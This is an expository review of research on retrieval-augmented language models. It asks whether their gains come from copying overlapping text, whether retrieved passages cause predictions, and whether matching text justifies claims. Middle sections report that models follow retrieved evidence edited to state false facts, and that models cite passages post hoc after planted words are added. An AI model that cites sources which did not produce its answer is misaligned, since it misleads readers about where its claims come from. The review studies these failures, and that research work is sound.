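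They first measured how much retrieval lowered the perplexity of each chunk, then compared this reduction with the number of tokens the chunk shared with the retrieved passages and with the closeness of their sentence vectors. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two orderings agreed perfectly, was 0.494 for shared tokens and 0.328 for vectors. The two measures had a correlation of 0.464 with each other, so they partly identify the same passages. Both compare the passages with the chunk that the model is about to predict, so a correct answer that appears in a passage counts towards the overlap no matter how the model arrived at it.

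They then replaced the vector search with BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by the words they share with a query:

$$\text{BM25}(q, D) = \sum_{t \in q} \text{IDF}(t)\, \frac{f(t, D)\,(k_1 + 1)}{f(t, D) + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\dfrac{|D|}{L}\right)}$$

The sum runs over the words t of the query q. IDF(t) is larger for words that occur in fewer documents, so a shared "Skye" adds far more to the score than a shared "the". f(t, D) is the number of times t occurs in document D, |D| is the document's length, and L is the average length. The constant k₁ makes each repetition of a word add less than the one before. At the value used here, 0.9, a word that occurs once in a document of average length scores its IDF, a word that occurs twice scores 1.31 times its IDF, and the score never exceeds 1.9 times its IDF, however often the word occurs. The constant b, here 0.4, sets how much the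 formula penalises long documents.

BM25 ignores word order and synonyms. It gives "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" the same score for any query, and "boat" adds nothing to a text's score when the query contains "ferry" instead.

The model's perplexity was 14.00 without retrieval, 10.87 with vector search and 8.95 with BM25. The model had trained with neighbours from the vector search, but switching to BM25 still increased the reduction in perplexity by 61%. The two searches found largely different passages, with only 22% of BM25's top four neighbours appearing anywhere in the vector search's top thousand.

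This is good evidence that RETRO benefits from shared words, but weaker evidence about whether it benefits from shared meaning, because perplexity depends on the probability of the exact next word. A passage that conveys the right content in other words can help a reader a great deal but barely change perplexity. Doostmohammadi and colleagues did not test the model on answering questions or writing freely, and they name both as limits of the work.

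A trained search can do better than BM25. In *Retrieval-Pretrained Transformer*, Rubin and Berant (2023) trained a model that looks up earlier chunks of the same long document. During training, a separate language model scored each candidate chunk by how much it raised the probability of the next chunk, and the search was trained to rank higher-scoring chunks first. The model had lower perplexity than a similar model that used BM25 on PG-19 (10.96 versus 11.44), another book collection (13.91 versus 14.60) and mathematical papers (2.77 versus 2.94). On computer code, both models scored 2.17. On all four datasets, a version trained to prefer word overlap did worse than the version trained on usefulness.

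Rubin and Berant also counted shared words and found that BM25's passages overlapped most with the text before the prediction, but not with the text that came next. The version trained on usefulness found passages that shared more words with the coming text than the version trained on word overlap did. The words that matter most are apparently those still to come, which can only be guessed at during the search. Wording still affected the training on usefulness, because BM25 had selected the candidates that the language model scored.

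### Overlap during training

More recently, in *Studying the Role of Input-Neighbor Overlap in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Training Efficiency*, Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann (2025) varied the neighbours a model received during training. They added RETRO's retrieval layers to an existing model of 345 million parameters and trained ten versions of it. For each version, they limited how many tokens a training neighbour could share with the 64-token input chunk, from very few to no limit at all. At test time, every version received ordinary neighbours.

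The versions limited to fewer than 32 shared tokens, or to any lower number, hardly learned to use retrieval, and their perplexity stayed at about 10 or higher. Versions with limits of 38 or more eventually reached about 5.6, mostly sooner at higher limits. Plentiful overlap seems to help the network learn to use the neighbours. However, versions with low limits also had less retrieved text to learn from, because the model received blank neighbours when too few qualified.

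Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann then replaced one of the four retrieved chunks with a paraphrase of the input, written by another language model. The version limited to 32 now learned to use retrieval too. The versions with high limits learned faster than before, even though the paraphrases hardly raised their average overlap. They therefore write that overlap is "not the full story". But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of meaning, because they designed the paraphrases to keep much of the original wording.

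They also tested these models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with relevant passages. The versions that had learned to use retrieval got about 11% of the answers exactly right, compared with about 5% for a version that had not. A question and the passage that answers it need not share a long run of words, so a model that learns from overlapping text can apparently do more than continue sentences it has seen before. However, giving a short answer that appears in the passage may still be a form of copying.

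Even this experiment used a small model by current standards. The other overlap experiments tested models from 2019 to 2023, most with well under a billion parameters, though RETRO went up to 7.5 billion. There appears to be no comparable test on a retrieval model from 2026. The experiments also don't cover systems that put retrieved passages into the prompt as ordinary text. Borgeaud and colleagues found that RETRO's benefit stayed about the same as the model grew, which is some reason to expect similar results at larger sizes. But Norlund and colleagues suspect that larger RETRO models improve mainly on tokens that don't overlap.

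### From overlap to copying

Copying means producing a continuation because it followed the same or nearly the same words in a stored text. The overlap experiments mostly show the weaker result that retrieval helps predict words the retrieved passages contain. In the kNN-LM this is true by construction, since a neighbour directly helps only if the word stored with it is the correct next word. So even a kNN-LM that represented meaning perfectly would show the same pattern.

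RETRO has no such restriction, but a passage that states the relevant fact will usually contain the answer anyway. Suppose the text is "The ferry to Skye leaves from" and RETRO retrieves the harbour notice "All Skye sailings now use the pier at Mallaig". A model that used the information in the notice would give "Mallaig" a higher probability, but so would a model that simply raised the probability of every word in the passage. Norlund and colleagues' method puts "Mallaig" in bucket 1 in both cases.

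A passage can also support a word that it doesn't contain. For example, a passage saying that the Skye ferry leaves from the last station on the West Highland Line would help a model predict the port's name if the model has learned where the line ends. RETRO gained nothing overall in bucket 0, which suggests that it rarely benefits from passages in this way. The result gives little evidence about passages that state the answer outright.

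Two of Khandelwal and colleagues' examples show that a short overlap in wording is a poor guide to whether a neighbour is evidence for the next word. In each, the neighbour with the most weight shares a run of just two words with the test text, "Bizet's Carmen" in one and "it develops" in the other. The first test text describes a singer's debut as Micaela and stops after "Bizet's", where the next word is "Carmen". Its neighbour says that Mahler brought five new operas to a theatre, including Bizet's "Carmen". That is evidence for the answer, though not proof, since Bizet wrote other operas. The second test text describes a mushroom and continues "In age, it develops". Its neighbour says of a different species, "At maturity, it develops". What one mushroom develops is poor evidence about another, and the neighbour mainly shows how such descriptions tend to be worded.

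Long overlaps are more informative than short ones. Two people writing independently rarely produce the same twenty words in a row, so a run that long usually means that one text comes from the other or that both share a source. If a model relied only on a passage's content, it should also predict about as well after two matching words as after ten, provided the passage states the same fact. The steep fall in loss that Norlund and colleagues found as runs get longer is therefore better evidence of copying than their total for all overlapping tokens, even allowing for how they sorted the tokens.

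But a short run doesn't rule out copying. The Anzac Day passages are nearly identical, but because the wording differs just before "Turkey", Norlund and colleagues' method would count a run of only three words ending in "honour". Even a very long run doesn't show that the passage fails to support the answer. The stored Anzac Day sentence describes the same ceremony as the test text, so it supports "honour" even if the model merely copied the word.

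## Does the retrieved text cause the prediction?

Saying that a model copied a word from a stored passage means that the passage caused the prediction. The overlap experiments make this likely for large groups of words, but they can't determine whether it is true of any single word. The kNN-LM is the best model for studying single words, because its final probability is a sum with a separate term for each neighbour.

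### Reading a neighbour's share off the sum

In the rugby example from Khandelwal and colleagues, the final probability of the correct word, "development", is the neighbours' part plus the base model's part:

$$0.25 \times 0.998 + 0.75 \times 0.124 = 0.2495 + 0.0930 = 0.3425$$

Almost all of the neighbours' part comes from the sentence about the team's captain, Joseph Warbrick, so that sentence supplies 73% of the total. This figure doesn't have to be estimated, or approximated with a second model, because the program computes the probability by this same multiplication and addition. Saying that the sentence supplied 73% of the probability is therefore a faithful but partial explanation.

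### Taking the neighbour away

Without the Warbrick sentence, the probability of "development" would depend on which words the other 1,023 neighbours end in. Those neighbours hold only about 0.002 of the weight between them, but the model would scale them up to form the whole neighbour distribution. The probability would therefore not necessarily fall to 0.093, the part that comes from the base model.

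If almost none of the other neighbours' weight is on "development", the probability does fall to 0.093. It could be as high as 0.193 because of rounding. The Warbrick sentence's weight and the neighbours' total for "development" both round to 0.998, so they can differ by at most 0.001. At that maximum, the other neighbours' weights add up to about 0.0025, and 40% of that is on "development". The paper prints only three of the other neighbours. One of them, about games with anime or manga adaptations, also ends in "development", but its weight is less than one millionth. Deleting the Warbrick sentence therefore lowers the probability by at least 0.15, to between 0.09 and 0.19.

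The rescaling follows a simple rule. Let w be the weight of the deleted neighbour and P the neighbours' total probability for the word it supports:

$$\text{amount supplied} = \lambda w \qquad\qquad \text{fall after deletion} = \lambda w \cdot \frac{1 - P}{1 - w}$$

This leaves out the replacement neighbour that the search brings in. With 1,024 neighbours, the replacement is the farthest of them all and has little effect. The fraction on the right is never more than 1, and it shrinks as more of the other neighbours point to the same word. In the ferry example it was one half.

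The paper has three more examples with enough figures for the same calculation. (The weights printed for the Anzac Day example add up to slightly more than one, so they don't allow it.)

| Predicted word | Final probability | From the top neighbour | From the base model | After deleting the top neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| development | 0.343 | 0.250 | 0.093 | 0.09 to 0.19 |
| 1998 | 0.617 | 0.234 | 0.377 | 0.47 |
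| Carmen | 0.281 | 0.089 | 0.125 | 0.23 |
| develops | 0.013 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

In the "Carmen" example, the sentence about Mahler supplies 0.089 of the probability, but deleting it lowers the probability by only 0.052, because other neighbours also end in "Carmen". One of them is about a London theatre that hosted the premieres of operas such as Bizet's. Deleting every neighbour that ends in "Carmen" would lower the probability to 0.125, if none of their replacements ended in it. That fall of 0.156 equals the amount those neighbours had supplied together.

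Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when it has several causes and would still have happened if any one of them had been absent. "Carmen" is a partial case. A full case would arise if the datastore held the Warbrick sentence twice. Each copy would supply about 0.125 of the probability of "development", or 36% of the total, but deleting either copy would lower the probability by less than 0.001.

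A different test avoids this problem by leaving the copy in place and changing its stored next word from "development" to "game". The entry's vector comes from the preceding words, so the search still finds the entry and gives it the same weight. "Development" loses exactly the 0.125 that this copy supplied, and "game" gains it. So in a kNN-LM, contribution also measures how much the prediction depends on the stored word while the weights stay fixed. Deletion measures what the model would have done without the text, which depends on what else is in the datastore.

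Neither figure shows whether the neighbour changed which word the model would choose. The "1998" example concerns U2's PopMart Tour, and the text stops after "1997—". A passage about the same tour supplies 0.234, but the base model alone gave "1998" a probability of 0.503, so a program that always picks the most probable word would pick "1998" with or without the datastore. In the mushroom example, the top neighbour supplies about 60% of the probability of "develops", but that probability is only 1.3%.

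### Where the weights come from

These calculations hold the base model fixed, so they miss part of the stored text's effect. The base model had trained on the same text, so the Warbrick sentence could affect the prediction in two ways. It was a neighbour, and it had also helped to set the parameters that produce both the base model's 0.124 and the vectors used in the search. Deleting the datastore entry removes only the first effect. Measuring the whole effect would require retraining the base model without the sentence, which would also change every distance in the datastore. The 73% is the sentence's share as a neighbour, and its full influence is probably somewhat larger.

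In other experiments, Khandelwal and colleagues came close to isolating the datastore's effect. They trained a model on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and gave it a datastore of nearly 3 billion, most of which it had never trained on. Perplexity fell from 19.59 to 13.73, lower than the 15.17 reached by a model trained on all 3 billion tokens with no datastore. They also gave a model trained on Wikipedia a datastore of books, and its perplexity on other books fell from 34.84 to 20.47. Stored text can therefore improve predictions without having shaped the model's parameters.

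The weights also need explaining. The Warbrick sentence has about 8,300 times the weight of the sentence about another rugby club because its squared distance is smaller by 9.0. The distances come from the base model's network. The sum identifies the passage that raised the probability, but it doesn't show whether the captain's name, the tour or the sentence's grammar brought the two vectors together. One could find out by changing these details one at a time and measuring the distance again.

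The shares also depend on settings that researchers choose because they lower perplexity. Dividing the distances by a temperature of 2 would shrink the ratio of 8,300 to its square root, about 91, even with the same stored texts. This doesn't make the original shares wrong, since the settings are part of the model that made the prediction.

### An improvement that partly survives without the datastore

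Xu and colleagues found that a little over half of the kNN-LM's improvement, which they put at 55%, didn't need stored passages. The last step of an ordinary language model compares its final vector with one learned vector for each item in the vocabulary, about 33,000 in their case. The kNN-LM's search similarly compares a vector from slightly earlier in the network with nearly 150 million stored ones. They removed the datastore and trained a second set of 33,000 vectors to work with that earlier vector. Mixing this new output layer with the base model lowered perplexity from 21.75 to 20.35, while a datastore lowered it to 19.10.

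They couldn't reproduce the rest of the improvement this way. Giving each vocabulary item several learned vectors didn't consistently help further, but the kNN-LM kept improving almost in proportion to the size of its datastore.

Xu and colleagues also found that approximate search works better than exact search, which casts some doubt on the view that the benefit comes simply from finding the most similar passages. Perplexity was 19.74 with exact neighbours and exact distances, compared with 19.17 for the usual approximate search. Part of this gap arose because the standard temperature didn't suit exact distances, but even after tuning, approximate neighbours did somewhat better than the truly nearest ones. Xu and colleagues suspect that exact search fits too closely to text the base model has already trained on.

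These results show that, averaged over a test set, much of the improvement doesn't require retrieved passages, and the closest passages aren't always the most useful. They don't show that the Warbrick sentence had no effect on "development". The model with the extra output layer is a different model, so even if it predicted "development" just as well, the Warbrick sentence would still supply 73% of the kNN-LM's probability.

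The average also doesn't show which words each method helps with. Xu and colleagues calculated the perplexity that would result from using, for each word, whichever component gave the correct word the higher probability. It would be 14.08 when choosing between the base model and the datastore, and 16.95 when choosing between the base model and the learned layer. So for some words the neighbours must do considerably better than the learned layer. These could well include words that follow a rare and very similar sentence, as "development" does.

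### Models that read the passage

RETRO and models that take retrieved passages as part of their input have no such sum, because they mix the passages inside the network. The effect of one passage can therefore depend on the others. Suppose one passage says that the Skye ferry leaves from the end of the West Highland Line, and another says that the line ends at Mallaig. Either passage alone might raise the probability of "Mallaig" only a little, while both together might raise it a lot. We would need a rule to divide the increase between them, and different rules would give different shares.

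We can still change what the model receives and see how its predictions change. The simplest change is to switch retrieval off, as Norlund and colleagues did with RETRO. This measures the effect of all the passages at once, and the result depends heavily on how the model was trained. In *Search From the Start*, Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents with search queries and search results inserted into the text. On new Wikipedia articles, their model of 360 million parameters had a perplexity of 7.44 with the retrieved text and 7.96 without it. They trained another version with summaries of the document it was learning to continue, which contained the facts it needed. Its perplexity was 5.03 with such summaries and 10.17 without. Retrieved text also affected the predictions of an ordinary model of the same design, which had not been trained on inserted search results,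 but it made them worse, raising perplexity from 7.57 to 10.01.

Replacing one passage with another is a narrower test, but two passages usually differ in subject, names and length, so a change in the prediction doesn't show which difference mattered. Editing a single detail is more precise. In RETRO, someone could edit the text stored after a chunk without changing which pair the search returns. The same is true of editing the stored word in the kNN-LM.

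Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether editing retrieved text changes the predictions of models that receive it as ordinary input. They took 1,000 facts from documents the models had trained on (though one caption calls the facts "held-out") and had another model edit the retrieved evidence to support a false value. For example, a passage might give Albert Einstein's year of birth as 1889 instead of 1879. They then measured the log-probability of the true value minus that of the false one, so a positive number means the model gives the true value a higher probability.

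In their 1.4-billion-parameter model, after further training on conversations with searches, the average was 0.21 with no evidence, 0.82 with the original evidence and −1.47 with the edited evidence. If these are natural logarithms, the true value was typically 2.3 times as probable as the false one with the original passage, and the false value was 4.3 times as probable as the true one with the edited passage. The 3.3-billion-parameter version also switched to the false value, but less strongly, with an average of −0.93. Models whose training included searches only at this later stage switched too, with averages between −0.57 and −1.07.

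This is good evidence that the retrieved text causes predictions in these models, because on average they followed the edited evidence even when it contradicted facts they had seen in training. It is weaker evidence about which features of the text they followed. The edited passages pushed predictions towards the false value more strongly than the originals pushed them towards the true one, possibly because the editing model stated its value more plainly than the original text did. If so, the edit changed more than the value. Replacing 1879 with 1889 also changes both the passage's meaning and the word the model can copy, so a model that merely raised the probability of any year in the passage would pass this test.

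*CLADE* (2026) compares two edits that help separate these possibilities. It uses 130 questions whose answers belong to a broader category in a catalogue of diseases. One edit replaces every mention of the answer with the category's name, and the other deletes every sentence that mentions the answer. Both prevent the model from copying the answer, but the first keeps the surrounding facts. If a model chooses the specific answer more often after the replacement than after the deletion, the edited sentences must have influenced it. This wouldn't show that the choice was justified, because a broad category seldom establishes which of its members is the right answer.

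Overdetermination also affects these tests. A model may answer correctly from a passage, then give the same answer from its parameters or another passage after the first one is edited. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that the passage played no part. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) allow for this in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, where they hold that if a model relied on a passage, altering the relevant information should change either the answer or the way the model reaches it.

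### Passages that a model cites

Many systems that read retrieved passages also cite them, and readers take a citation to show where the answer came from. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the passage supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. A model might instead produce the answer from memory and then cite a passage that fits, which they call post-rationalization. To test for this, they took short phrases from the answers of Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model, and added them to other documents. The model then cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was chosen at random, and in 57% when the model had earlier marked it as relevant but had not cited it.

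Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control. The model answered questions from five passages and cited one passage after each sentence. Khan and Bhuyan then took four consecutive words from a sentence in the answer, added them to the end of a passage the model hadn't cited for that sentence, and ran the model again. In one case, the model had said that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. They added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The answer stayed the same, but the model now cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still there.

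This happened for 14.0% and 14.8% of cited sentences in two question sets based on Wikipedia, 9.1% in a third, and 2.9% in a set based on web pages. The control rate is zero because the input without the added words is identical to the original. Other versions of the test show why a control is necessary. When Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in passages that the answer already cited elsewhere, and counted any citation of those passages, the rates were between 79% and 90%, compared with 100% without the planted words.

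The results show that matching words can change which passage the model cites without changing its answer. They don't show which passage, if any, the answer came from. Khan and Bhuyan note that the model may only have been following its instructions to answer from the passages, since the altered passage now contained the words. They hadn't checked individual cases to see how often this applies. They also always put the words at the end of a passage, so position may have affected the results.

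Evidence from inside a model supports the same conclusion. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" with either a one-sentence document containing the answer or an irrelevant one of similar form. They copied parts of the network's internal state from one run into the other to see which parts made it add a citation. Copying the state at the word "Uganda" in the question could restore or remove the citation, though the question was the same in both runs, apparently because the network had marked the name there as one that also occurred in the document. The state at the answer itself was not among those with the most effect. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that name matching can determine whether the model cites, in a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer.

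Their main experiments used one model and very short documents. They measured only whether the model preferred an opening bracket to a full stop after the answer, so they provide evidence about when it cites but little about how it found the answer.

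## Does a text with the same wording justify the prediction?

The sentence about Warbrick supplied most of the probability of "development", but that alone doesn't make it evidence for the word. In the other four predictions from Khandelwal and colleagues ("honour", "1998", "Carmen" and "develops"), the neighbour with the most weight ends in the correct word, but only two of these four neighbours give a reader good grounds for expecting that word.

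### What the four neighbours state

The near-identical sentence about Anzac Day supports "honour" as directly as any passage could, because if the stored sentence is true, so is the completed test sentence. But the same fact would also make the test sentence true if it ended in "commemorate" or "remember", and only the wording of the stored sentence favours "honour" over them. Another neighbour, with almost no weight, also ends in "honour". It is about fighter pilots who gathered 25 years after a comrade's death, so it has no bearing on Anzac Day, though it does suggest that people often write "gathered to honour".

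For "1998", one neighbour is about when U2 played "Sunday Bloody Sunday" and gives the dates of the PopMart Tour in brackets. A reader could learn from it when the tour ended, so it fully supports the word. Another neighbour, about construction delays after the El Niño winter of 1997–1998, ends in the same word but contains no information about U2.

The "Carmen" text says that a singer named Gauthier made her operatic debut in 1909 "as Micaela in Bizet's". Micaela is a role in *Carmen*, so anyone who knows the opera can complete the sentence. The model predicted the right word, but none of the printed neighbours mentions Micaela. Khandelwal and colleagues comment that the model has memorised the fact that Bizet wrote *Carmen*, but the sentence about Mahler, which has the most weight, doesn't show which of Bizet's operas Gauthier sang in. If the text had named Leïla, the heroine of *The Pearl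 Fishers*, the sentence about Mahler would have been just as good a reason to predict "Carmen", which would have been wrong.

Another neighbour in this example shows how poorly a passage's effect on the prediction can match its content. It describes a piano piece with "Carmen" in its title, based on themes from "Georges Bizet's", and the next word is "opera". A reader could learn from it that *Carmen* is by Bizet, but it adds probability to "opera" and none to "Carmen".

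In the "develops" example, the test text is about the mushroom *Mycena maculata*, but the neighbour with the most weight is about a morel, which belongs to a different genus. The other three neighbours printed are about species of *Mycena*, and they end in "generally", "has" and "can". All four weights are small, between 0.018 and 0.031. The morel sentence shows how people write about ageing mushrooms, but not what *Mycena maculata* does. Nobody could check the claim "it develops" yet anyway, because the text hasn't said what the mushroom develops.

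### Predicting text and making a claim

A text supports a predicted word by making that word likely to be correct, but "correct" can mean either that the writer used the word or that the word makes the sentence true. People who disagree about whether matching text justifies a prediction often have different meanings of "correct" in mind.

On one view, a language model's task is to estimate which word comes next, and what followed the same words before is the right evidence for that estimate. Training and perplexity both reward only accurate estimates of the next word. If seven out of ten similar contexts continued with "develops", then 70% is a sensible estimate for the next one, and making it requires no knowledge of mushrooms. On this view, the morel sentence is a good reason for the prediction.

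This argument assumes that the new text comes from the same kind of source as the stored text. When it doesn't, retrieval can make predictions worse. In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2025) gave the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 a datastore of Wikipedia articles, news and reviews, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 10.63 to 9.74. With a datastore of mathematics textbooks instead, its perplexity rose from 10.63 to 11.33.

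The opposing view is that readers take the output as a claim about the world, and that a string's frequency in a corpus does not support the claim it expresses. Someone who asks a chatbot where the Skye ferry leaves from, for example, takes the answer "Mallaig" as telling them where to go.

The two views give different answers when a corpus repeats a falsehood. Suppose forty travel pages all contain the sentence "Ferries to Skye leave from Oban", when the ferries actually leave from Mallaig. "Oban" is a well-supported guess about what the next travel page will say, even after we learn that the pages are wrong, because the next page will probably repeat the mistake. But the same answer would send a traveller to the wrong port. So the predictive view is right about text, but matching text can't justify an answer to the traveller's question unless the people who wrote the corpus tend to be right.

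The opposing view works well for this case but goes too far. If forty passengers had each noted in a diary that they boarded at Mallaig, their agreement would be excellent evidence. The diaries and the travel pages both repeat one port forty times, but they differ in how the sentences came to be written. A theory of when repetition counts has to account for that difference.

### Copied text as testimony

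Philosophers call it testimony when someone tells us something, in speech or in writing. According to Gelfert's *Testimony* (2018), most of them agree that it is an important source of knowledge and mainly disagree about how and when people learn from it. If they are right, copying is not an objection in itself. A person who reads "Mallaig" in the ferry company's timetable and repeats it is justified in saying it. On this third view, a copied passage justifies a prediction when its writer was a reliable source on the matter.

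Philosophers disagree about how much the reader has to know about the source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two main camps. Reductionists hold that we need positive reasons to think a speaker is reliable, and that these reasons can't rest entirely on testimony. Non-reductionists hold that we may believe what people tell us unless we have a reason to doubt it. They argue that otherwise small children couldn't learn anything from their parents, and a visitor to a foreign city couldn't trust a stranger's directions.

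The philosopher Jennifer Lackey describes a case that counts against the non-reductionists. Someone finds a notebook that aliens have dropped. It is written in what looks like English, and according to it, hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt this, but believing it seems irrational. A retrieved passage shown without its source is in some ways like the notebook, because the reader may not know whether a harbour master or a novelist wrote it. But the reader at least knows that people wrote it and what sort of corpus it came from.

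Knowing that a corpus is generally reliable doesn't fully solve this. Some reductionists think it is enough that testimony in general is mostly true. Their critics reply that testimony is too mixed for that, since your friends may be very reliable about their own taste in music and unreliable about politics. The datastore that Geng and colleagues call "Wiki" is similarly mixed. About 140 million of its 609 million tokens come from Wikipedia, 443 million from news, and the rest from product and film reviews. A kNN-LM gives a careless review the same weight as an encyclopedia article at the same distance.

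The writer of a retrieved passage was also addressing somebody else. This matters on the assurance view, which holds that testimony justifies a belief because the speaker personally vouches for it to the hearer. But if your friend tells you the ice cream shop is open and a stranger overhears, the stranger seems to have as good a reason to believe it as you do. If so, readers of a datastore can learn from writers who were not addressing them, but only what those writers asserted.

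Geng and colleagues report an error of this kind. When asked which supermarket chain is the largest in the UK, the base model correctly answered "Tesco", but with a datastore it answered "Asda". One of the retrieved passages was a news item about Christmas-style opening hours in which the words "Supermarket giant" come just before "Asda". The news item may be reliable, but its writer didn't claim that Asda was the largest chain.

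By this standard, the U2 passage is testimony about the date of the tour, the stored Anzac Day sentence about what people do on that day, the Mahler sentence about a theatre's programme, and the morel sentence about morels.

A source can give a true answer without giving knowledge. In an example from Sanford Goldberg, Fred, who is normally truthful, tells Wilma that Barney has been at a conference all day. In one version Fred knows this, and in another he has made it up and it happens to be true. Wilma seems to know where Barney was only in the first version, although everything looks the same to her. Goldberg concludes that her justification depends partly on how reliably Fred's statement was produced. For retrieved text, it also depends on how reliably the search picks a passage relevant to the question. In the "Carmen" example, the writer was probably right about Mahler, but it was luck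 that the opera mentioned most often was the one Gauthier sang in.

### Many copies of one source

The forty travel pages might all have copied one guidebook. If so, they provide about as much evidence as the guidebook alone. On one theory of testimony, a hearer inherits whatever justification the speaker has for the belief, so if the guidebook's author was guessing, the pages have no justification to pass on, however many there are.

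A simple calculation shows how much independence matters. Suppose that Oban and Mallaig are the only possible ports and seem equally likely at first, and that any writer who looks into the matter names the right one with probability r. If n writers look into it independently and all name Oban, then

$$\frac{P(\text{Oban})}{P(\text{Mallaig})} = \left(\frac{r}{1-r}\right)^{n}$$

If r is 0.8, Oban is 80% likely given one writer, 94% given two, and 98.5% given three. Forty pages that copied one writer leave it at 80%. The ferry actually leaves from Mallaig, so the reader would still be misled, but wouldn't be nearly certain of the wrong answer. Real pages often fall between these extremes, because some of the people who copied the sentence may have checked it.

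The kNN-LM has no such correction. Suppose the datastore also holds the true sentence "Boats for Skye depart from Mallaig" at distance 1, and each copy of the false one is at distance 2. With one false copy, Mallaig gets 73% of the neighbour probability. With three copies, Oban leads with 52%, and with forty it gets 94%. In general, n copies at the same distance have the same total weight as one sentence that is closer by the natural logarithm of n, which is 3.7 for forty copies.

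Counting every copy can be right for predicting text. If a sentence about Skye has appeared on forty pages, the next page about Skye may well repeat it, and the model's prediction should reflect that. Much of the kNN-LM's improvement on Wikipedia came from long repeated sequences like this. But a reader who sees forty matching passages is likely to mistake them for forty independent sources.

Long identical passages usually share an origin, so the closer the match, the less likely a second passage is to add anything to the first. For example, the stored Anzac Day sentence could justify completing the test sentence, provided its writer was reliable. But it would be poor corroboration for someone who had already read the completed sentence and wanted to check it, because both sentences almost certainly come from the same writer.

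### Questions with right answers

If matching text supports predictions about text better than claims about the world, then a datastore should improve perplexity more than it improves answers. Geng and colleagues tested this with Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used nine classification tasks that they thought pattern matching could solve, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, and eleven that they thought required reasoning. These included questions that combine facts from several documents, and school mathematics. The table gives the average change in score, in points, when the model used the mixed datastore of Wikipedia, news and reviews. (The averages are calculated from the published scores.)

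| Base model | Nine classification tasks | Eleven reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | +0.7 | −0.7 |
| Llama 3 | +0.1 | −0.7 |
| Mistral | −0.3 | −0.3 |

Both effects are small, though Geng and colleagues report that they are statistically significant (p = 0.036 for classification and 0.0007 for reasoning). The classification gain disappears with the mathematics datastore (p = 0.661). The paper's text reports a three-point drop on two sets of questions drawn from Wikipedia, but its table shows drops of less than one point. The results support the claim that better perplexity didn't lead to better reasoning, but they are weaker evidence that retrieval does much harm.

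Even the perplexity gains depended partly on shared wording. When Geng and colleagues removed every evaluation document that shared eight consecutive words with the datastore, Llama 2's improvement on Wikipedia text fell from 0.89 points to 0.18. Mistral's improvement disappeared, and its perplexity rose from 12.58 to 12.72.

An example in the paper shows that the method can fail even when it retrieves the right information. The question asks which two rivers meet in the town where Copsi went to live after becoming earl of Northumbria. One retrieved passage says that the king sent Copsi back to York, and another says that York lies at the confluence of the Ouse and the Foss. A person who read both could answer the question. But the datastore raised the probability of "Ouse" only from 0.02 to 0.03, while it raised "founded" from 0.01 to 0.08, partly because the search had also returned a passage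 about a publisher called Two Rivers Press. The formula has no step for drawing a conclusion from two passages combined.

Geng and colleagues also made retrieval perfect, by putting the test questions and their answers into the datastore.

| Questions | Perplexity, without → with datastore | Accuracy, without → with datastore |
|---|---|---|
| OpenbookQA | 255.76 → 9.41 | 55.8% → 95.6% |
| Natural Questions | 112.56 → 8.91 | 23.6% → 46.4% |
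| HotpotQA | 158.26 → 8.15 | 25.1% → 49.9% |

On the last two sets, the model still got about half of the questions wrong even though the answers were available. Geng and colleagues conclude that even perfect retrieval doesn't let a kNN-LM determine the right answer, and that this limits how well it can reason.

A simpler explanation may be that the test results reflect the neighbours' low weight more than they reflect reasoning. At a perplexity of 8.91, the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 0.11. The scores without a datastore are those of Llama 3, for which the paper lists a λ of 0.1. If the test used that value, neighbours could add at most 0.1 to the right word's probability, even if they all pointed to it. The model would still predict another word if the base model gave it a probability more than about 0.11 higher. OpenbookQA is multiple choice, so a small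 increase in the right option's probability is usually enough, which would explain why accuracy there reached 95.6%.

Giving the neighbours more weight wouldn't solve the problem. Geng and colleagues searched for the best λ on each task with ordinary retrieval, and found it was about 0.2 on two of the sentiment tasks and 0.09 on a third, but close to zero on all three sets of questions in the table. The neighbours should get a lot of weight when they contain the answer and almost none when they don't, but a fixed λ gives them the same weight in both cases.

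A retrieved text could also be a poor reason for a correct answer. One task gave the model a review that called something "humorous, artsy, and even cute" and asked for its tone. Llama 2 wrongly answered "negative", and retrieval from a datastore of mathematics textbooks corrected this to "positive". One of the retrieved passages explained how data were scored and included the words "higher scores indicate a more positive". Geng and colleagues call this success coincidental. The preprint (Geng, Zhao and Rush, 2024) also concluded that correct answers are often the result of "spurious correlations", but the published conclusion omits that sentence, and the few printed examples couldn't establish how often this happens.

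### Later results

*Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (Nishida, Morishita and colleagues, 2025) bears indirectly on these findings. It examined which words the neighbours help predict, using GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and a version of WikiText-103 rearranged so that the test text contained more rare words. The datastore still lowered perplexity, from 17.30 to 15.68. But for tokens that occurred fewer than about 100,000 times in the datastore, the neighbours on average gave the correct token a lower probability than the base model did. The gap was widest for tokens with 1,000 occurrences or fewer, such as "FreeBSD", mostly because the search found no neighbour that ended in them.

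This matters for claims about the world, because the word that makes a sentence true or false is often a rare name. Khandelwal and colleagues give examples of neighbours helping with facts and names. But they chose those examples from cases where the neighbours did much better than the base model, so the examples can't show how often a datastore helps with a rare fact.

The benefit on classification tasks also looks unreliable. *Memory Decoder* reports that, on the same nine tasks with GPT-2 models, a kNN-LM averaged 67.24 and the base model 67.45. A small network trained to imitate the neighbour distribution averaged 69.79, but about three quarters of its gain came from a single task.

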